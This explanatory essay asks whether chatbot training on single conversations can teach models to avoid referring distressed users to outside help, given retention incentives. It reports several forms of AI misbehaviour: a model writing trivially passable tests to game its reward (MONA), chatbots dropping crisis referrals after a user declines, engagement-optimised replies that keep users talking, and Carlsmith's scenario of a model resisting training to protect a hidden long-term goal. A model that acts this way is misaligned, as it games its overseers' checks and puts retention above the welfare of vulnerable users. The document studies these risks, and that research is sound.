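# Whether training on single conversations can teach chatbots to avoid referring users elsewhere

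## How chatbots are trained and what a referral can cost

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. They then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and keep a certain tone. Much of this further training consists of scoring the model's replies and adjusting the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made this approach standard.

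People bring personal trouble to chatbots as well as homework and code. A chatbot can respond by continuing the conversation or by referring the person to someone else, such as a friend, relative, counselor, or crisis line. A person who finds help elsewhere may use the chatbot less often afterwards, and companies care about that. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve users' well-being, lists usage-based pricing and retention goals among the incentives that shape these products. This raises the question of whether the lost visits can affect training and teach a model to refer people elsewhere less often. That could happen without anyone at the company intending it, as long as some number used in training goes down when the user stays away.

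### Replies, comparisons and updates

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the OpenAI training method that later ones build on. The team hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The model then produced several answers to the same prompt, and the contractors ranked them. The team used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. The last step used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The language model answered each prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and an algorithm adjusted the language model toward answers with higher scores. The contractors preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3,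 which had over 100 times as many parameters.

In his textbook on the method, Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the usual form of the reward model. Each reply gets a score r, and the probability that a person prefers reply 1 to reply 2 depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two replies with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a reply that leads by one point has about a 73% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the human comparisons as well as possible. The scores are calculated only from the prompt and the reply, so they don't account for what the user did the following week.

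In the final step, researchers treat the language model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible reply a probability. A policy gradient update then makes replies with above-average reward more likely and the others less likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward for drifting from the starting model, because the reward is at best a proxy for what people want and, as Lambert explains, optimizing a proxy too hard makes the model worse. If a model already refers people readily before this stage and the penalty is strong, a small difference in reward will change its behavior only a little.

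It also matters who compares the replies. A contractor who ranks two replies to another person in distress won't be in that person's next session, so the ranking can't reflect what happens there. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues more generally that RLHF teams collect feedback at the time of the interaction, which favors replies that win immediate approval.

Commercial training has grown more complicated since 2022. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes nearly the same loop for ChatGPT (a prompt, sampled replies, ratings, an update), but the ratings depend on many things, including correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. In the 2026 recipes that Lambert describes, preference training is one stage among several. Other stages reward answers that a program can check, as in mathematics, or merge several specialist models into one. The leading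 companies have not released full details, so outsiders can describe the loop with some confidence but cannot list everything that affects the reward.

### Where an episode ends

Reinforcement learning divides experience into episodes, stretches of interaction that each end with a reward and a reset of the training environment. In chess, an episode would be one game, and an opening move can earn credit for a win forty moves later. The training horizon is how long after an action its consequences can still affect the training update for that action.

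For a chat model, an episode is usually very short. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as one generated response, from its first token to the token that ends it. Lambert likewise counts one prompt and one completion as an episode. The next prompt comes from a dataset, so the model's reply doesn't affect it.

A standard piece of notation can mislead here. The quantity that reinforcement learning maximizes is the return, the sum of all rewards after an action, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

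G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training of language models sets γ to 1, so that later rewards in an episode count in full. But the sum excludes anything that happens after the episode ends, whatever the value of γ.

A long chat history doesn't make training account for what happens after a reply, either. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early paper from Anthropic, the prompts could contain several rounds of earlier dialogue, but training covered only the next response, so nothing that happened after it counted.

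The alternative is to treat the whole conversation as one episode. In *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024), the state is the transcript so far, the action is the chatbot's reply, and the user's next message is a partly random result of both. Training can then reward or penalize a reply in the second turn for what happens in the ninth. This requires a source of user messages during training, and the Anthropic team expected to need a separate language model for that. It also requires a way to decide when the conversation is over. In *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), a conversation can end when no further message comes, or with an outcome such as a resolved complaint or a purchase. There is no public information on how far the big consumer chatbots have moved to this kind of training.

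Longer episodes bring the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which earlier action deserves the credit or blame for a later outcome. Zhang (2026) surveys the problem in *From Reasoning to Agentic* and puts a typical RLHF response at around 500 tokens. Models that work as agents, using tools over many steps, take from 10 to more than 100 turns. The simplest methods spread one final reward evenly over everything the model produced, so a wrong step in the third turn gets the same penalty as dozens of correct steps after it. The same problem arises in training a chatbot when a user leaves annoyed after nine replies but the trouble started with the fourth.

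### Four time scales

A reply can have consequences well after the conversation ends. This section distinguishes four time scales and, for simplicity, assumes that each session, meaning one visit by a user, consists of one conversation.

| Time scale | What it covers | What a company could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | One user message and the reply to it | A rating, a comparison, the next message |
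| Conversation | All the turns of one session | Its length, whether the user's problem got solved |
| Run of sessions | Visits over days or weeks | Whether and how often the user returns |
| Whole time with the product | First visit to last | Subscription renewals, the date the user left |

Standard RLHF optimizes individual turns, and multi-turn methods extend this to whole conversations. Feedback over longer periods is familiar from recommender systems, the software that picks videos or products for people. In *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives*, Rastogi, Saito and Joachims (2025) distinguish immediate responses such as clicks, the weekly return rate, and subscription renewal, and they apply the same scheme to chatbots. Slower signals provide less data to learn from. They also point out that even a policy that is perfect on the fast signal can do substantially worse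 on the slow one, and a referral could matter in such cases.

*Long-term Measurements* (2026) states without qualification that existing reinforcement learning for language models takes only immediate human preferences into account. This is a fair description of the common training method, but it is too broad to cover everything researchers have built. The conversation-level methods already count later turns, and *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts several user behaviors over several time horizons.

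### Referrals and return visits

A referral is a reply that directs the user to a friend, relative, professional or other human source of help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly wider definition that includes advice to be near another person. Retention means whether and how often a user comes back for later sessions. It differs from "retention engagement", a category in *INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark for companion-like behavior in chatbots. That category covers replies that try to keep the user talking beyond what the question needs, whether or not the user later returns.

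Current chatbots differ in whether they keep referring a person in trouble to outside help after the person declines it. Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, in which a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion of outside help. Almost every first reply contained a referral. After the first refusal, some chatbots repeated the referral up to ten times, while eight of the 17 dropped it immediately in at least half of their conversations. When Claude Opus 5 had given crisis line numbers and the user preferred to keep talking, it answered, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere," though it did go on to ask about the user's safety. Because the conversations were scripted, the audit cannot show how either kind of reply affects return visits.

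Three questions about those visits are easily confused: whether a referral leads to fewer sessions, whether anyone records the loss, and whether that record affects the update applied to the referral. Answering yes to one does not settle the others.

OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company therefore has data on return visits, but an overall return rate does not show the effect of any single reply. Someone who phones a sister and stops opening the app counts the same as someone who got bored. The rate affects the model only if somebody trains on it or uses it to decide which model to release. Referrals could reduce the number of sessions or increase it, since a person who got good advice may trust the chatbot more.

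### A distressed user and two replies

Suppose a user writes late in the evening, distressed after a breakup and unable to sleep. Reply A kindly suggests calling a sister tonight and a counselor in the morning. Reply B is equally kind but continues the conversation. Suppose, for illustration, that the expected rating on a scale from 0 to 1 is 0.70 for reply A and 0.66 for reply B, and that the user comes back for an average of 6 later sessions after reply A and 10 after reply B.

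If the rating is the whole reward, A wins by 0.04 and training makes the referral more likely. The four missing sessions make no difference. Now let each later session add a small amount w to the reward:

Reward for A = 0.70 + 6w

Reward for B = 0.66 + 10w

Reply B scores higher than the referral once 4w exceeds 0.04, which happens when a return visit is worth even slightly more than a hundredth of the rating scale (w > 0.01). When w is 0.005, the referral still scores higher, 0.73 to 0.71. The two replies tie at 0.76 when w is 0.01, and reply B scores higher, 0.86 to 0.82, when w is 0.02.

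The threshold is the gap in ratings divided by the gap in sessions. If the referral led to one fewer session instead of four fewer, w would have to pass 0.04. If raters preferred the referral more strongly, the threshold would rise in proportion. The rating part of the reward belongs to a single turn and is available at once, while the session part takes weeks to measure.

Ordinary RLHF has no term for later sessions, so w is formally zero, but people disagree about whether it is zero in effect. One view is that the loss can't affect training on single conversations, because the episode ends before the user has a chance to stay away. Another is that the loss has an indirect effect, through signals inside the conversation that correlate with return visits, or through the choice between finished models, as the forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* suggests. A third is that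 it has an effect only when the reward itself spans sessions, so that the visits missing after reply A count against reply A.

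## The case that single-conversation training cannot count lost sessions

The claim that lost sessions can't affect ordinary training rests on the formula for the policy gradient update. Deriving the formula shows where a later visit would have to appear in it.

### What the update contains

Write s for the prompt, including any earlier conversation, a for the reply, π(a|s) for the probability that the model gives to that reply, and R for the reward. The average reward on the prompt, summed over all possible replies, is

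J = Σ π(a|s) R

Training moves the model's parameters in the direction that raises J fastest. That direction is the gradient ∇J, which lists how quickly J changes with each parameter. The parameters affect the probabilities of the replies but not the reward for any particular one. Since ∇π = π ∇log π,

∇J = Σ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) R = E[∇log π(a|s) R]

where E is the average over the replies the model produces. Developers usually subtract a baseline b, such as an estimate of the average reward on that prompt:

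∇J = E[∇log π(a|s) (R − b)]

The baseline makes the update less noisy without changing its average. The probabilities of all replies add up to 1, so raising some means lowering others, and E[∇log π(a|s)] is zero. It stays zero when multiplied by any number that doesn't depend on the reply, such as the baseline.

Because an episode is usually a single reply, R can be calculated as soon as the reply is written. *RAPID* (2025), which presents a training method for small models, treats the task as a contextual bandit, a problem with one situation, one action and one reward. The reward is calculated before any user has read the reply or stayed away because of it. Calculating R at the end of the conversation would include later turns of the same session, but nothing from the next one.

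The update is easy to work out for the distressed user and the two replies. Suppose the model chooses only between reply A (the referral) and reply B, and a single parameter θ sets the probability p of reply A through p = 1 / (1 + e^−θ). Then ∇log π is 1 − p for reply A and −p for reply B, and the expected update to θ is

p(1 − p)(R_A − b) − (1 − p)p(R_B − b) = p(1 − p)(R_A − R_B)

With p at 0.5 and ratings of 0.70 and 0.66, the update is 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01, so the referral becomes slightly more likely. The calculation doesn't include the 6 and 10 later sessions, so the update would still be 0.01 if reply B brought the user back a hundred times or reply A drove every user away for good. The later sessions can change the update's sign only if someone includes them in R. If each session adds 0.02 to the reward, as in one of the earlier cases, the rewards are 0.82 and 0.86 and the update is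 −0.01.

R can still correlate with what the user does later. A company could also train a model to predict return visits and use the prediction as reward, which a later section covers. The argument here is only that R is set before the user skips any visits, so the actual missed visits cannot change it.

### When the later sessions are training data too

A company may repeatedly collect conversations from its users, train on them and release the new model. If reply B keeps the user, four extra conversations could end up in training, each with its own rewards. A model that retains its users would then receive more reward over the whole training run, so it seems that training should favor it.

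The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this reasoning in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, which is about whether models might fake good behavior during training to gain power. After talking to several researchers who know reinforcement learning better than he does, he tentatively concluded that the reasoning fails for at least some training algorithms. An example with two sessions shows why.

Let a₁ be the model's reply in the first session and a₂ its reply in the second, with rewards R₁ and R₂. If the user doesn't return, R₂ is zero and there is no second reply to update. Training that aimed at the total of both rewards would use

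E[∇log π(a₁|s₁)(R₁ + R₂ − b₁) + ∇log π(a₂|s₂)(R₂ − b₂)]

Training on each conversation separately uses

E[∇log π(a₁|s₁)(R₁ − b₁) + ∇log π(a₂|s₂)(R₂ − b₂)]

The second expression lacks the term E[∇log π(a₁|s₁) R₂], which would credit the first reply for bringing about the second session or making it go well. The second session is still used in training, but its reward multiplies only the gradient for the second reply.

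Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved a more general version. They studied a common form of the update that discounts later rewards but gives every time step equal weight. If each session counts as one time step and the discount factor is zero, their formula describes training on separate conversations. The update adds up the improvement available in each situation, weighted by how often that situation occurs. It leaves out how changing the policy would change which situations occur, which is the part that matters to a company worried about lost users. *Classical Policy Gradient* (2019) derives the same omission.

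Carlsmith raises another doubt in a footnote and leaves it open. If a reply in the first session leaves the user in a good mood, the second session may earn high ratings whatever the model writes. Because the same model wrote the replies in both sessions, those ratings might strengthen the habits that created the good mood.

His example is an agent that each day either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. After a generous day, today's agent gets 10 points for giving or 11 for taking. After a selfish day, it gets 0 or 1. If the agent can't tell which kind of day came before, both kinds are equally likely, and it gives half the time, it averages 5.5 points. Giving after a generous day earns 4.5 more than that average, which looks like a strong push toward generosity.

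Taking on the same good day, however, earns 5.5 more than expected. With p at 0.5, the formula from the breakup example gives these figures:

| Start of the day | Giving, compared with 5.5 | Taking, compared with 5.5 | Expected update toward giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | +4.5 | +5.5 | −0.25 |
| Bad | −5.5 | −4.5 | −0.25 |

The good start adds 10 points to both options, so it cancels out. Baselines leave the expected policy gradient unchanged for the same reason. If the starting point contributes an amount c to the reward, and c doesn't depend on today's choice, then E[∇log π(a|s) c] is zero. This holds even though the agent's own earlier choice produced the starting point.

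The cancellation holds only on average, so in a short run an agent that happens to give on several good days in a row will drift toward giving for a while, and it could also drift the other way. The cancellation also requires replies from the model being trained. If a company has a new model imitate highly rated conversations from its logs, each log contains only an older model's reply, with nothing to balance it. A variant that kept more users would then have more conversations in the logs, and the new model would imitate it more.

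Many current training methods compare replies explicitly. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several replies to the same prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score, usually dividing by the spread as well. Suppose four replies in a user's second session score 0.60, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.50. The average is 0.55, so the differences are 0.05, 0, 0 and −0.05. If an earlier reply had put the user in a better mood and raised all four scores by 0.20, the average would rise to 0.75 and the differences would stay the same. The effect of the user's starting mood cancels within each group, without averaging over many groups. A reward model trained on comparisons between two replies to one prompt has a similar property, since only the difference between their scores affects the fit.

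GRPO can also score longer stretches of behavior. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), a study of agents trained in one domain and used in another, notes that the method extends to multi-turn tasks when the only reward comes at the end, so each whole attempt gets one score. For a chatbot, the attempts would be alternative continuations of one conversation, and the effects of anything that happened before they branched would still cancel out when their scores were compared.

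Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, used this cancellation on purpose. They trained a model to do the buying for a simulated wholesale business. They restored the business to its state on a particular morning, let the model continue from there four times, and compared the profits. All four continuations shared the profit from earlier days, so it did not affect the comparison.

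### More practice with the users who stay

Retention can still change how many conversations of each kind the model trains on. If a company keeps drawing prompts from its live product instead of a fixed dataset, the user who got reply B could supply ten more conversations and the user who got reply A only six.

This can affect referrals. Suppose that the people who return most often want long, friendly chats, and that raters of those sessions prefer replies that keep the chat going. More training on such sessions makes the model chattier in them. Because the same parameters produce its replies to everyone, it may also become chattier with a distressed newcomer.

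Nota and Thomas give an extreme example of this, using a single-parameter agent that must follow the same policy in every situation and has a discount factor of zero. If p is its probability of choosing action 1, the first situation in each episode pushes it toward action 1 with strength 2p(1 − p), and a later one pushes it toward action 2 with strength 4p(1 − p). The later push is stronger, so the agent ends up choosing action 2 almost always. Its total reward per episode falls toward −99, whereas always choosing action 1 would have earned +99.

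So the mix of training situations can override what would be best in the first situation. This effect differs from an incentive to raise the long-run total, because in this example it drives the total to its minimum. In the chatbot case, whether the effect increases or reduces referrals depends on what raters prefer in the additional sessions. If frequent visitors show signs of relying too much on the chatbot, and raters reward referrals in those sessions, the four extra conversations will teach the model to refer more. Either way, training gives the earlier reply no credit for the visits it produced.

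### Tests with simple learners

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether algorithms that should respond only to immediate reward do so. In their terms, an incentive for a behavior is present if the behavior would increase performance. It is revealed to a learner that would pick up the behavior more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. It is hidden if the learner acts as though the incentive weren't there. A learner may also fail to pursue a revealed incentive, for instance because the behavior is too hard to learn. For chatbots, the argument so far is that an incentive to retain users can be present in a training run but hidden from a policy gradient that treats each conversation separately.

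Their test for reinforcement learning is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own later self. Each round, the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and on its previous choice, which it can't observe.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now and lowers the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −1/2. An algorithm passes the test if the agent learns to defect, because that shows it isn't giving up present reward for future reward. In the breakup example, defecting corresponds to sending the referral for its higher rating and losing the later sessions.

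REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient derived above, passed the test with its discount factor at zero, because the agents almost never learned to cooperate. They learned to cooperate more often when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which copies the best-scoring learners. A later section covers those results.

Q-learning, another standard algorithm, gave a result that supports this case less well. With the discount factor again at zero and no selection between learners, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time in 3 of 5 runs. Q-learning in this form keeps a running average of the reward for each action, usually takes the action with the higher average, and occasionally tries one at random. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the agent would defect. But an agent that mostly repeats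 its previous action gets a skewed sample. Its cooperative moves mostly follow cooperation and earn 0, while its defections mostly follow defection and earn −1/2.

The two averages can then stabilize each other. An occasional defection after a stretch of cooperation earns 1/2, which raises the agent's average for defecting, so it switches to defecting. Its next defections earn −1/2, which lowers that average until the agent goes back to cooperating. In the cooperating runs, both averages stayed near −0.07.

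The effect is fragile. In a larger set of 30 runs, 10 ended in cooperation. Krueger and colleagues also had to give the agent one artificial memory of a defection that went badly and treat the first round as if it followed cooperation. Without a start of this kind, the agent always learned to defect. Once established, though, cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 steps, up from the original 3,000. So a discount factor of zero doesn't by itself guarantee that an algorithm will ignore the future.

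Q-learning failed here because it averaged rewards across different starting points without correcting for them. A company could make a similar error with a chatbot if it judged reply styles by their average thumbs-up rate across all sessions. Chatty replies might then get credit for the good mood of users who had stayed because of earlier chatty replies. Comparing several replies to the same prompt would remove that error.

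The behavior can also occur by accident, even when the incentive is hidden. In another experiment, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site whose recommender learned only to predict clicks. Showing an article increased that type of user's interest in its topic, and how much the article interested users affected how likely they were to return, so the mix of users drifted even under ordinary training. A chatbot's habits could likewise cause it to gain or lose users without any training pressure to do so.

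### Experiments with language models

The agents in the prisoner's dilemma had one parameter or two running averages. Later experiments used language models, but none involved people who could stop using a chatbot.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues came closest to testing the argument directly in *MONA* (2025). The Google DeepMind team had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve programming problems in two steps, first writing test cases and then writing code that had to pass them. They rewarded the tests for being correct but not for being thorough. Ordinary reinforcement learning over both steps taught the model to write tests that were trivial to pass. When the team trained each step only on its own reward, the model didn't learn to do this in any of the ten runs they plotted. Its measured reward was lower, but its code did much better on separate, high-quality tests.

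They also proved that an agent trained one step at a time has no incentive to control later states or rewards, while an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. If each step is a whole conversation, the chatbot has no incentive to prevent lost sessions. The theorem assumes that the reward for an action doesn't depend on its later consequences. When the team let the overseer's approval depend on observed outcomes, multi-step tricks could come back. The same could happen if a rater scored a reply after seeing whether the user returned.

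Farquhar and colleagues point out that their method does nothing to prevent bad behavior that is rewarded within a single step, such as flattering a user. It also doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid long-term schemes, since it only removes the reward for them.

The opposite experiment gives early behavior credit for later episodes. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a small model, Qwen3-4B, got up to three attempts at the same puzzle or shopping task. The return for an action included the reward from its own attempt plus discounted rewards from later ones:

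G = g₁ + 0.6 g₂ + 0.36 g₃

Here g₁ is the reward still to come in the first attempt, and g₂ and g₃ are the rewards from the second and third. Setting the discount to zero instead of 0.6 would reduce this to single-episode training. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the model solved on the first attempt and within three attempts, both for this method and for the best method that trained on separate attempts.

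| Task | Separate attempts: first, within three | Credit across attempts: first, within three |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6, 44.1 | 42.4, 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0, 55.1 | 44.1, 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4, 75.2 | 67.8, 89.1 |

In MineSweeper and Webshop, the model trained with credit across attempts did worse on the first attempt and much better by the third. Jiang and colleagues explain this as exploration, in which the model uses early attempts to gather information for later ones. The models trained on separate attempts gained only two or three points from two more attempts. One would expect this pattern if a language model gives up present reward for future reward only when training credits it for doing so.

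However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cross-attempt credit. The model trained with it also carried a record of earlier attempts and its own written reflections into the next attempt, and training covered those reflections too. Part of the improvement may therefore come from memory, which has its own section. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) uses a similar setup, in which the model keeps the full transcript of earlier episodes.

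Bansal and colleagues simulated a wholesale business that is closer to a company losing customers. Restaurants and caterers that receive less than they ordered buy less in the following weeks. The model starts a new conversation each morning and keeps only its notebook and the business records. A single score measures the change in the value of the business over all 90 days.

Models that hadn't trained on this task seldom responded to losing customers, even though their job was to make a profit. Only 3 of 16 leading models earned more on average than a simple fixed buying rule. Bansal and colleagues examined nine of the models in 323 simulated quarters in which customers reacted to short deliveries. The models wrote down the link between short deliveries and falling orders in 69 of those quarters, and in 12 of the 69 they also extended protection against shortfalls to all six customers within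 three mornings of the note. This counts against the idea that today's models already pursue customer retention by habit, although running a produce warehouse differs greatly from comforting someone after a breakup.

When Bansal and colleagues rewarded a daily measure of restocking, the daily scores rose and the 90-day profit fell. They then trained the open model Qwen3.8-27B on whether its final profit beat that of an earlier run, and applied the result to everything it wrote over the last 5 to 30 mornings. On a business it hadn't seen, the trained model withdrew customer protection 1.0 times per quarter, compared with 5.8 times for the untrained one. Profit rose by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the effect was uncertain. Both versions had instructions to protect every customer from the first day, so the training made the model follow an existing instruction more consistently.

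### What counts as an episode, and goals that go beyond it

This argument depends on where an episode ends, and Carlsmith distinguishes two senses of the word. The intuitive episode is the natural unit the developers choose, such as a game of chess or a chat with one user. The incentivized episode is the period after an action over which training actively penalizes the model for ignoring consequences. If a training run lasts from January 1 to July 1, no update can respond to anything later, so the incentivized episode can't exceed six months and may be much shorter.

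The intuitive episode and the incentivized episode don't have to match. Even if a developer calls the prediction of one token an episode, a language model has a reason to prepare for later tokens, because standard training also rewards internal computation that helps predict them. In the Q-learning runs that ended in cooperation, each round was nominally an episode, yet the agent behaved as if the next round counted. For a chatbot, the intuitive episode is the conversation. The derivation above shows that under a plain policy gradient the incentivized episode does not extend beyond the conversation, but a different algorithm or an added layer of selection could extend it. Carlsmith recommends checking the details of each training process and running experiments, and Krueger's results support that advice.

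A correct horizon limits the direct pressure from training, but the model may still learn goals that extend past that horizon. Carlsmith gives the example of a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes, which could learn the goal of collecting as many as possible over all time. The two goals may produce the same behavior and earn the same reward in training, in which case no update would favor the ten-minute goal. Carlsmith suggests that goals may not come with time limits by default. A model that learns to solve a math problem in five minutes may still have the goal of getting it solved after the time is up.

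A chatbot could in principle acquire a lasting goal of staying important to its users in the same way, perhaps by generalizing from being attentive within each conversation. Training would push against that goal wherever it reduced reward. In the breakup example, choosing reply B to keep the user lowers the rating by 0.04, so the update makes that choice less likely. But if both replies were rated 0.70, the expected update would be zero, and the model would keep any preference it already had. The argument is therefore weakest when raters are indifferent between referring someone and continuing the conversation.

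Developers can look for such goals. In the coin example, Carlsmith proposes offering the model chances to give up coins now for more coins later, and training against that choice. He expects this to work best before the model understands that it is in training, because after that it might turn down the offer to protect its goal. He also suspects, partly on intuition, that longer episodes make goals beyond the episode more likely, because they give the model more practice at thinking about distant consequences. If he is right, moving from single replies to whole conversations would raise the risk somewhat, even though the reward still stops at the end of the session.

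A commenter on Carlsmith's post objected that the concept of the incentivized episode treats too much as true by definition. On this view, the definition establishes only which events cause the updates, and those updates could still encourage behavior whose effects come much later. For example, a developer could reward signs within the episode that a model cares about the distant future, and it would be odd to say that this training puts no direct pressure on the model to care about it. The commenter compares this to keeping a number x small, which also keeps x² small, whichever of the two one is adjusting. On this account, the pressure on long-term behavior depends on how reliably it accompanies the rewarded behavior.

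Carlsmith already grants part of this objection in the post, writing that a long-term goal can sometimes earn more reward within the episode than a short-term one, and that it is then natural to speak of direct pressure toward the long-term goal. The derivation still holds, because the 6 and 10 sessions don't appear in the update. But the objection does rule out the stronger conclusion that training on single conversations can't teach a model to retain users at all. If replies with higher ratings also tend to bring people back more often, this training will increase retention without measuring it. With the ratings assumed in the breakup example, the correlation is reversed, because the referral is rated higher but leads to fewer return visits.

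## The case that signals inside the conversation stand in for retention

Training on single conversations cannot measure whether a user returns, but it can use signals that tend to accompany a failure to return. A user who is losing interest may write shorter messages, ask for a different reply or stop answering, and a company can observe all of this before the conversation ends. If the company adds one of these in-conversation proxies for retention to the reward, and referrals lower that reward, training will discourage referrals even though each update uses only data from within the conversation.

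Retention takes a long time to measure, which gives companies a practical reason to use proxies. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, which describes work at the chatbot company Chai Research, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) say that companies often want to raise retention but that it is difficult and expensive to use as a measure. To find out how many users still come on day 30, a company has to run the chatbot for 30 days and keep the same users assigned to it, whereas it can see within minutes whether someone sends another message.

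### Adding the next message to the reward

In the breakup example, the referral (reply A) had an expected rating of 0.70, and reply B, which continues the conversation, had 0.66. Now suppose that the chance of another message from the user is 0.50 after reply A, because some people put the phone down and call, and 0.80 after reply B. If the company adds this signal to the reward with weight k,

Reward for A = 0.70 + 0.50k

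Reward for B = 0.66 + 0.80k

Reply B scores higher than the referral when k is above about 0.13, because 0.30k then exceeds 0.04. At k = 0.1 the referral still scores higher, 0.75 to 0.74, but at k = 0.2 it scores lower, 0.80 to 0.82. If the model starts out choosing each reply half the time, the expected update toward the referral falls from 0.01 with no proxy to 0.0025 at k = 0.1 and −0.005 at k = 0.2.

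The company can train a reward model on old conversations to predict whether the user will send another message. The reward model can then score each new reply as soon as the chatbot writes it, without waiting for the user to respond, so the episode is as short as in ordinary RLHF.

A signal inside the conversation can stand in for retention only if referrals lower the signal and the signal correlates with return visits. Of these two conditions, only the first affects the threshold for k, which is the gap in ratings divided by the gap in the signal. If the referral lowered the chance of another message only from 0.80 to 0.75, k would have to exceed 0.8. The second condition is the reason a company would choose this signal, and it determines whether the trained model will keep more users.

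### Ending a conversation without losing the user

Training here penalizes the end of a conversation. Suppose the session counts were reversed, with 10 later sessions after the referral and 6 after reply B. This could easily happen if the sister calms the user down and the user, remembering the chatbot's good advice, comes back with the next problem, while the person who kept chatting until two in the morning feels worse and deletes the app. At k = 0.2 the update would still be −0.005, so training would discourage the referral even though it keeps the user.

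The opposite error is possible too. Suppose reply C suggests calling the sister and then asks what the user would like to tell her. It has the same rating as reply A, 0.70, and the same chance of another message as reply B, 0.80, and the user comes back 6 times, as after reply A. At k = 0.2 it scores 0.86, more than either of the others, so training favors it even though the company gets four fewer sessions than with reply B. A chatbot trained this way might learn to put a question after each referral rather than refer people less often.

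A correlation between long conversations and return visits is also weak evidence that making conversations longer would bring users back. Lonely people may write more and come back more often whatever the replies are like. To isolate the effect of the replies, someone has to change them for a random group of users and then count who returns, as Chai did.

### Chai's experiment

On Chai's app, people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The 2023 study used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that is very weak by current standards. The team had trained it further on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it dull.

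Irvine and colleagues labeled old replies automatically, using what each user did next. Under the continuation label, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages. Raising K from 1 to 2 improved the results, but raising it further didn't. Under the retry label, a reply counted as engaging unless the user pressed the button to get a different one. The team then trained small reward models, based on GPT-2, to predict these labels.

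The two labels score a successful referral differently. Suppose the user thanks the chatbot for reply A, says in the same message that she is calling her sister now, and leaves after the chatbot says goodbye. Only one user message followed the referral, so with K = 2 the continuation label marks reply A as a failure. She didn't ask for another version, so the retry label marks it as a success.

To test retention, the team randomly assigned new users to different versions of the chatbot, with at least 10,000 people in each group, and tracked them for 30 days. The table shows the change relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

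| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

These are relative changes. If 10 of every 100 users would have been active on day 30 anyway, a 30% gain means 13.

According to the paper's summary, conversations became up to 70% longer, and this translated into a retention gain of more than 30%. The table doesn't support that direct link. The version with the 30.3% retention gain had conversations only 16.8% longer, and the label that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Adding the continuation label to the retry label raised retention by another 5.6 points, which is close to the margin of error.

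Rewarding continuation alone did bring more people back, though, so it was a proxy for retention on this app, but a weaker one than avoiding replies that people disliked. A company with only these figures would probably use both labels, and the continuation label would then count against the referral. It is hard to judge how often that would matter on Chai, since the study didn't measure referrals and most people presumably don't open a role-playing app to ask for a counselor.

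Conversation length also depends on things other than what the chatbot writes. When the team delayed each reply by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter.

For each user message, GPT-J generated four replies, the reward model scored them, and the user saw the highest-scoring one. GPT-J's parameters stayed the same throughout, so the study doesn't show a chatbot learning to keep users.

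Selection can still greatly change what users see. Suppose a model writes a referral half the time and the reward model always scores replies without one higher. The user then sees a referral only if all four candidates contain one, which happens about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). If the company switched the reward model off, referrals would return to 50%.

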